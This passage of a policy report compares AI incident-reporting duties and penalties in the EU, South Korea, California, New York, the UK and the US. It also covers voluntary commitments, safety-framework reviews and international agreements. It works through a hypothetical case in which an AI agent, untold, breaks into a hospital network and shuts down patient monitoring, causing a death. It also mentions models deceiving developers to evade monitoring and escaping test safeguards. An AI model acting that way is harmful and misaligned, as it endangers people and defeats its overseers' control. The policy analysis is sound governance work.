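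The most likely obstacle to a federal statute is disagreement over whether it should set a minimum that states can add to or a ceiling that they cannot exceed. Trump has demanded "one Federal Standard", so he has little reason to sign a statute that California could add to. Trahan had already met significant resistance to the three-year limit on state laws, and her party now has less need to offer such a limit. In the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. New York's Act and the first of Illinois's duties take effect two days before the new Congress begins, so a federal ceiling would have to remove duties that developers in three states were already carrying out.

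## Incident reports and penalties compared on one case

Suppose a US developer with annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion offers a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all four jurisdictions. A software company uses the model to build an agent that finds and fixes faults in its customers' computer networks. Though nobody told it to, the agent breaks into the network of a hospital that is not a customer and shuts down the system that monitors patients, one of whom dies. A week later, the software company works out what happened and tells the developer.

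The developer and its model are large enough to face the strictest duties in the EU, California and New York. They also face the strictest duties in South Korea if the model meets the two extra conditions there. For each regime, the hospital is assumed to be in that jurisdiction.

### What the developer must report

| Regime | Reportable? | To whom | Deadline for the first report | What becomes public |
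|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; five days under the code | No duty to publish the report |
| South Korea | Yes under the draft notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | None in the act; the draft notice sets out three stages | No duty to publish the report |
| California | Probably, as a "loss of control" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymous yearly summary |
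| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Probably, as a "loss of control" | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymous yearly summary |
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to models | – | – | – |
| United States, federal | No duty specific to models | – | – | – |

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including a single person's death. The Act sets no number of days for reporting, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The hospital case involves both a cyberattack and a death, so the five-day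 deadline comes first. The two-day deadline would probably not apply if staff got the monitoring system working again the next morning.

The five days run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the week in which only the software company knew does not count. The code also covers a link that the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood". The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must explain the root cause, including the inputs the model received, what it did in response and which safeguards failed. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has said reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that this remains to be seen in practice.

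California's definition is narrower. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers in its file), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
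- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

One death falls far short of the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the hospital case is reportable only if it counts as a loss of control, a term the Act does not define. It probably counts, because the agent attacked a network that nobody had told it to touch. If a criminal had ordered the attack on the hospital, the model would have stayed under its user's control, and the death would probably not be reportable. The EU would require a report in both cases.

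The Californian report is also much shorter. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the agent still has access to the hospital's systems, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

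New York uses the same definition and the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start before the developer has reached a conclusion, as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A developer that spent two weeks deciding whether the agent had been out of control could more easily defend the delay in California.

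South Korea's act and its decree require the developer to have a risk management system and to file the results of its safety work with the minister, but Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of both, lists no duty to report a particular incident. The three-stage reports come only from the unfinished notice, so the developer has no fixed deadline unless the ministry has issued the notice since August.

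### What other laws add

The hospital has its own reporting duties under general law, some with shorter deadlines. In the EU, it must normally send the cybersecurity authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and South Korea also sets a 72-hour deadline if the break-in exposed patients' records, and British cybersecurity rules give an NHS hospital 72 hours to report a serious disruption. Under US federal health privacy law, the hospital has up to 60 days to report a breach that affects 500 or more patients. A 2022 federal statute also provides for critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, under rules written by the cybersecurity agency CISA.

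The public may learn more from these older laws than from the AI statutes. The US health department publishes a list of large breaches, with the name of each hospital. In England a coroner would probably investigate the death, and could write a public report on how to prevent another. By contrast, California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised, combined information. California's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. New York's is due a year later.

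But the hospital's investigators might find the intruder's commands and the address they came from without learning that an AI agent typed them or which model it ran on, so the hospital couldn't report those facts. The software company and the model's developer have the logs that would show them. The frontier laws place their reporting duties on the developer, so none of them requires the software company to report the incident. The EU has separate rules for makers of high-risk systems, but those duties don't start until December 2027, and a network repair tool may not count as high-risk. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to tell product makers and users how to report incidents to them.

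### If the developer files nothing

The conversions below use round rates of $1.15 to the euro and 1,500 won to the dollar, or 1,725 won to the euro. Turnover of €20 billion a year is about €55 million a day, or €38,000 a minute.

| Regime | Maximum penalty for the missing report | In euros | Time the developer takes to earn that much turnover | Non-financial power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3 percent of turnover | €600 million | 11 days | Order the developer to reduce the risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
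| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | €870,000 or €2.6 million | 23 or 69 minutes | None over the model |
| California | $1 million | €870,000 | 23 minutes | None over the model |
| South Korea | Nothing at first; 30 million won for ignoring an order | €17,000 | 27 seconds | Order the developer to correct the violation or suspend the service |
| United Kingdom | None | €0 | – | None tied to the missing report |
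| United States, federal | None | €0 | – | None tied to the missing report |

The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. That should not be difficult if the developer knew of the death and chose not to report it, but it would be much harder if the software company had never told the developer.

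A developer that fails to report a critical safety incident could commit more than one violation in California and New York. Its safety framework has to describe how it responds to such incidents, and breaking that framework is a separate violation. If the developer committed in its framework to reporting incidents to the state, the penalties could total up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York, where the maximum is higher for a second violation. Even $4 million would be less than 1 percent of the EU maximum.

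In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face these penalties. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would therefore break the law by not reporting an incident, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under the Act.

South Korea can fine the developer only for disobeying an order to correct the violation, not for the missing report. The grace period matters less than usual here, because the ministry can still investigate a case that involves a death. According to Cooley, the ministry can also order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. This is its strongest power, because losing Korean customers for a week would cost this developer far more than €17,000.

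The zeros in the British and American federal rows cover only the penalty on the developer for not reporting on its model. The hospital could still be penalized for failing to report a data breach, and the patient's family could sue the developer for negligence in any of these places. In the United States, damages for a single death can exceed the full Californian penalty.

### Three changes to the facts

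| Regime | Model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Internal use before release | Released weights run by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Still reportable | Disputed | Still reportable if the developer learns of it |
| South Korea | No high-performance duties | Unclear | Still reportable under the draft notice, if the developer learns of it |
| California and New York | Not reportable | Still reportable | Depends on whether the person running it lost control |
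| United Kingdom and US federal | No duty | No duty | No duty |

**A smaller model.** A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the Korean and American thresholds of 10²⁶. If the rest of the case is unchanged, only the EU still requires a report. California's statute encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, and New York's has no such clause. This scenario is realistic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

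**Internal use before release.** Suppose the developer's own researchers were running the agent on an unreleased model when it reached the hospital. The result in California and New York would be the same, because their definition of an incident doesn't depend on whether the model has been released. Their reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

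The duty might not cover an agent running on an early version of this model, from less than halfway through training. Although the company becomes a frontier developer when training begins, the model becomes a frontier model only once its training has passed 10²⁶ operations.

Whether the EU requires a report is disputed, as it is for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the AI Act excludes research and testing before release. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026) questions in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* whether the Act required OpenAI's report. The code supports the broader reading, since signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not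 the code, so it could not fine a signatory for failing to report an incident outside the Act's scope.

Under the Californian definition, the Hugging Face incident could hardly count as a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", because nobody is known to have been hurt. It would have been reportable in California only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the Act describes. Under the EU's code, a serious cyberattack is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

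South Korea's law is unclear on whether it covers internal use. Article 32 covers risks throughout a system's life cycle, which suggests that it does. But according to Shin & Kim, the law defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, and the developer in this case has not yet provided the model to anyone.

**Released weights.** Finally, suppose the developer published the model's weights and a stranger ran the agent on rented computers. The EU's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the code includes incidents to which a model contributed indirectly, so the developer must still report the incident. But it has no logs and may never hear about the incident. The code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, but these sources are unlikely to help if nobody has identified the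 model.

In California and New York, a developer that learns of the death probably has to report it if the agent escaped the stranger's control. If the stranger ordered the attack, the developer had no means of stopping it but probably does not have to report it, because nobody lost control of the model. Deliberate attacks are the more likely misuse of a downloaded model, so the state laws would not require reports of many of the cases that worry critics of open release.

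### What a binding duty adds

Suppose reporting the hospital death would cost the developer €50 million in lost contracts. A developer that cared only about money and expected the maximum EU fine of €600 million would report if it thought its chance of being caught was above about 8 percent (50 ÷ 600). But the Commission has never fined a model developer, and a first fine could be much smaller. If the developer expected a €60 million fine, that chance would have to exceed 83 percent. In California, a single $1 million penalty would not outweigh the €50 million loss even if the developer was certain to be caught.

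This calculation understates companies' reasons to report, because they also care about their reputation, their staff and the risk of a lawsuit. Within the calculation, only the EU's fine could change the decision, and that depends on the AI Office finding out.

The AI Office can probably best uncover unreported incidents by asking developers directly. Uuk reported in November that it had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, and the duty to report gives officials a reason to keep asking. A developer can be fined separately for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. If it hides the hospital death, then the next time the AI Office asks, it must either admit that it should have reported the death earlier or lie and risk that separate fine.

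California's reporting duty adds little financial pressure, but the law's whistleblower rules could help reveal the missing report. The people who decided not to file it would probably work alongside safety staff protected by those rules, any of whom could tell the attorney general that the company had broken the Act. Hospital staff could also report the incident through the state's confidential portal, which is open to the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so the state may be less likely to learn of a missing report.

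In South Korea, a binding duty currently adds little beyond the possibility of an order. If the ministry finishes its notice, the developer will have a fixed timetable and officials will be able to tell when a report is late. The fine is too small to matter to a company of this size, so the duty's effect will depend on whether the ministry is willing to suspend a popular service.

The UK and the US federal government would learn of the model's role in the attack only if the developer told them or someone traced the attack back to the model. A voluntary report could arrive as quickly as a compulsory one. But if the developer said nothing and officials later discovered the link, they could not penalise the developer for failing to report.

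## Whether promises and legal duties change what developers do

Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI to President Biden's White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, so it got none if the search found no documents. Two researchers scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately. They agreed on 363 (75.6 percent), and the whole team discussed the rest.

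The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple got four points, or 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies did best on promises that also help to sell a product:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
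| Report what it should not be used for | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share safety information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Test the model for every risk named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some points are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. A company that made no audio or image models could get all four points for watermarking audio and images, which equals Apple's total score. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although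 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A bigger problem with the evidence is that nobody scored the companies in July 2023, before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the first group's higher average reflects how careful those companies already were more than any effect of signing early.

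The promise to share information with government is more likely to have changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies to score on it, because they signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, a year after making the promise. But the institute did not exist when they made it, so the change may have depended as much on the new agency as on the promise.

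### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, a promise that outsiders can check relatively easily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

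Publishing a safety framework doesn't commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

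All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell when a model had exceeded that level of risk. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The researchers work for the campaign group SaferAI. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for an industry this young, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their study measures only what companies wrote. A developer might test its models thoroughly despite having a vague framework, or ignore an excellent one.

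They did find that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. California's law now addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks.

### What changed once the duties were law

Much of what California requires in a transparency report was already normal practice. All 16 companies in the White House study had described their models' abilities by the end of 2024, and all but Apple had listed inappropriate uses. Finding the same information in a report on a 2026 model is therefore weak evidence that the law worked. Disclosures about protection against theft would be stronger evidence, because most companies had published nothing about it and the frameworks California requires must now cover it.

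Anthropic is the clearest before-and-after case, and its critics think the change was for the worse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an exchange between the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its own safety policy, and that the new document had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. He also objected that the third version of the main policy dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly safety measures, such as strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of Mythos.

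The law may have encouraged the first change. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but not for promising little in it. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to include only what it is sure to do in the legal document and put its more ambitious goals elsewhere. That would make the remaining promises more reliable but less demanding. This explanation fits the Anthropic case, but the exchange doesn't establish the company's motive. The explanation also doesn't account for the second change, which weakened the company's own policy.

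The first public complaint about a breach came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. The group said the framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that it could find no sign of those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that it required the safeguards only in narrower circumstances, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

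The complaint concerned a possible violation of state law, whereas a year earlier it would have concerned only a broken promise, and OpenAI had to argue about what its own wording meant. But the ambiguity also helped OpenAI, because an official can hardly penalise a company for breaking a commitment that can reasonably be read in opposite ways.

The summer's incidents are harder to interpret. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, which is some evidence that companies will report serious incidents without a legal duty. However, Hugging Face could have told the public itself, so OpenAI had a strong reason to speak first. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law, which it once opposed, to models still in training, according to The Next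 Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California's formal investigation into the incident is continuing. The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement also describes broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California laws, but it includes no finding that OpenAI broke SB 53.

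Outsiders can learn less about the effect of the EU's code, because signatories send their model reports to the AI Office. Researchers can still test the models themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public dashboard that organises evidence about models under the code. Its evaluations include harmful requests about hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The project does not certify that any model or company complies with the code. A dashboard like this can show that a model answers a dangerous question, but not whether the developer ran the tests it described to the AI Office or whether the results affected the release.

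The EU's rules may already have affected reporting, because OpenAI filed a serious incident report about Hugging Face that it may not have owed.

### What an outside reviewer saw

Public documents can also look more reassuring than the evidence behind them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report*, which assessed the danger of catastrophic harm from its models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, read the internal version of the section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

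Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the public version could therefore reach the same conclusion about risk but trust the monitoring too much.

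This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could check less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic allowed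 METR to list what was missing, so readers know how much they cannot check.

Earlier reviews had found similar weaknesses. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 found that the company generally presented its evidence clearly, but that its reasoning was weak in several places. Anthropic sent METR a revised version before the review came out. METR's May 2026 review found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

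All these reviews concern Anthropic, which chose to give METR access. They can't show whether other companies' reports are better or worse, so it would be a mistake to rank Anthropic below a competitor that has never shown an outsider the internal version of its report. The reviews also show that scoring public documents, as the White House study did, can miss weaknesses that a reader with more access would find.

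### Why the cause is hard to establish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had safety frameworks before California's SB 53 made them a legal duty, so the law can't be credited with the existence of those frameworks in 2026. Companies also helped shape the rules. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. A company that lobbies for a duty it already meets will look compliant even if the law doesn't change its conduct.

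Researchers also can't easily tell what prompted a change, because a large developer will probably publish one framework for all its markets. If the developer adds a section on model theft, the reason could be California's law, the EU's code, the Seoul promise or a customer's concerns.

The timing of events in 2026 made it harder to tell whether the law had changed developers' conduct. OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the AI Office gained its power to fine model developers on 2 August. By late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra describes this as a response to the incidents, which seems more likely than a response to the European fines, since their start date had been set for two years. But a researcher who compared June with September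 would find that conduct had improved soon after enforcement began and might credit the AI Act.

Models also became much more capable over the same period. A developer whose new model can break into networks has more to test and report than it did a year earlier, even without a new law.

### What a better test would compare

A better study would score the same developers before and after a duty began, and compare their change with that of developers the law did not cover. Suppose the average score rose from 30 to 45 percent among covered developers and from 15 to 25 percent among uncovered ones. The law could then account for at most 5 percentage points of the 15-point rise, because uncovered developers improved by 10 points without it.

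Such a small effect would be hard to detect. On the White House study's scale, 5 points is one and a half indicators, and its two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. The researchers would have to fix their criteria in advance and hide each document's date from the scorers. There are also few companies to compare, and those below California's thresholds differ from OpenAI in much more than their legal duties.

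A study could address this by comparing the same company's reporting on different risks. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not biased hiring tools. If a developer's reporting on hacking and weapons improved after January 2026 while its reporting on bias stayed the same, growth or a general change of attitude would be less likely to explain the difference. The summer's hacking incidents could produce the same pattern, so the study should look separately at the months before July. It should also check whether the company had moved staff from bias to hacking, which would exaggerate the improvement.

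An evaluation should measure developers' conduct as well as their paperwork. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that grading a company against a vague commitment leaves a lot to interpretation. One alternative is to turn each commitment into specific controls first. For example, "we test models for dangerous abilities" might become "a named team completes this set of hacking tests before release, and an executive signs the results". A reviewer could then use the logs to count the tests completed before release. If a developer had promised 40 such tests across a year's releases and finished 34 in time, its completion rate would be 85 percent, which the reviewer could compare with its rate in the year before the law.

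Officials are better placed than academics to do this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks and let government verify what companies say. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and the AI Office can demand model reports and test results. Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, could produce counts like these for several developers at once.

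Even if a law made every developer run the tests it promised, the results might tell the public little about whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks they report.

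## International agreements already in place

Some current legal requirements first appeared in an international agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Less than two years later, California made this a legal requirement for large developers.

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, and it doesn't have to be law. The treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never come into force, yet between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have carried one out. Signing a promise doesn't create a norm by itself, because if companies ignore the promise and nobody objects, nobody will expect them to keep the next one.

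Agreements on AI take several forms. The table shows how each might deal with testing a model's hacking ability.

| Form | Who agrees to it | Example | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments, sometimes with companies | Governments agree that developers should test | Criticism |
| Company pledge | Developers | A developer promises to test every new model | Criticism, and perhaps a consumer law case |
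| Reporting scheme | Whoever chooses or has to report | A developer answers set questions about its tests | A missing or empty report |
| Technical standard | Experts in a standards body | The standard specifies the test network, the model's tools and the number of attempts | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Treaty | States | Each state must make its developers test | The state breaks international law |

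A treaty normally binds a state only after that state has ratified it (given its formal and final consent) and enough others have done the same. Even then, it usually binds the state and not AI developers, so each state still needs its own law to make developers comply.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) counts more than 25 signatories of the summit's Bletchley Declaration, including China, the EU, the UK and the US. South Korea also signed. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that they would work together to identify the risks. They also accepted that their national approaches might differ, so the declaration is compatible with both the EU's long statute and the UK's lack of one.

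The Seoul summit produced the more specific Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories include most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and three Chinese companies. The UK and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, announced the commitments but took on no duties under them.

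As written, the companies' promise not to deploy models that pose intolerable risks goes further than California's law, which gives no official the power to stop a release. But each company decides what level of risk is intolerable, and many had still not published a framework by late 2025.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the UK and the US, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code came out of a process that G7 leaders had started at Hiroshima. The EU takes part in the G7 and supported the code. South Korea is not a member, but it belongs to a wider "friends group" of countries that back the process.

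The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before and after release, publishing their abilities and limits, protecting them from theft and sharing information about incidents. It is voluntary, and at first nobody could tell which developers were following it. In February 2025 the OECD, an economic organisation of mainly rich democracies, therefore opened a reporting scheme. Developers fill in a seven-section questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations sent in the first set of answers.

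Developers answer the same questionnaire, so readers can compare their answers. However, the OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and developers that act very differently can give the same answer. For example, a developer that gives outside experts two days to try to misuse a model and one that gives them two months can both truthfully report that outside experts tested it.

### The Council of Europe convention

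The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty on this list. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the US all signed on the first day. South Korea did not sign. Because it is not a member of the Council and took no part in the drafting, it can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force.

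The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but none of them had ratified it by the end of 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and the Trump administration has since resisted international oversight of AI.

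A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that AI systems used by its public bodies, or by companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI systems, either by applying the treaty's rules to those companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each state must report to a conference of the parties on what it has done and have an effective domestic oversight mechanism.

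The convention is much better suited to dealing with the biased hiring tool than the model that can break into networks. It requires states to have ways of assessing harm to people's rights and to give victims remedies, but it has no rules specific to frontier models, no compute threshold and no required tests. It also excludes national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Even if all four jurisdictions ratified it, it would not settle whether developers must report a model's escape during testing.

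### The network of institutes

National testing bodies have their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The EU, the UK, the US and South Korea were founding members, but China was not. Its original name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its main work is to make test results comparable. If one institute gives a model 20 attempts at a hacking task and another gives it 100, they may reach different conclusions about the model. Members have therefore run joint exercises, including one that tested AI agents in several languages, to find out how such choices affect the results.

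The network can help the four institutes test a model in the same way, but it has no power over developers, so it can't get the institutes access to the model. Of the four members discussed here, only the EU can order a company to open a model for evaluation.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI but do not tell governments what to do. All UN members can discuss policy at the dialogue, and its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI or places duties on developers.

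The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The UK and South Korea take part as UN members. The EU has no vote, though its member states do.

The Security Council held a separate high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. At the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This would fill a gap, because the EU requires reports of some incidents that California does not, and regulators who pooled their figures would be counting different things. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for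 measuring what models can do.

### Refusals at Paris, agreement at New Delhi

The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It had about 60 signatories, including the EU, South Korea and China. The US and the UK refused to sign, for different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

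India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time 88 countries and international organisations, including all four jurisdictions and China, endorsed the closing declaration. It focuses on sharing the benefits of AI widely, and its proposals are voluntary. It attracted more support than the Paris statement partly because it required so little. Several leading developers also made two modest promises, to publish anonymised information about how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

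### The autumn of 2026

Some governments became more ambitious after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in the summer. On 21 September, the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cited systems that had got round testing safeguards. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call, which asks for mandatory testing of frontier models and raises the possibility of an international oversight body. The call is a declaration and does not commit the leaders to making the binding rules they asked for.

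On 9 November a smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which is separate from the 2025 summit statement. The Dutch government published the text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Heads of state and government signed it, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the signatories, although all three had signed President Trump's accord in September.

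The call has three main parts:

- a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with non-sensitive results published in a standard format and kept in a public repository
- responsibilities for each kind of participant, including a promise by developers to build ways of shutting down their models
- shared reporting of incidents and early warnings, with confidential channels for whistleblowers

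The shutdown promise explicitly covers training and internal use, so it applies to incidents like the one in the summer. But it covers only operations the developer controls, which excludes any copy of a model that other people have downloaded.

Another passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". This commitment has substance in France, where the EU's rules apply, but not in the UK, where no authority has set binding safety standards for frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak. The criticism is fair, since the text sets no deadlines and assigns nobody to check whether the signatories keep their word.

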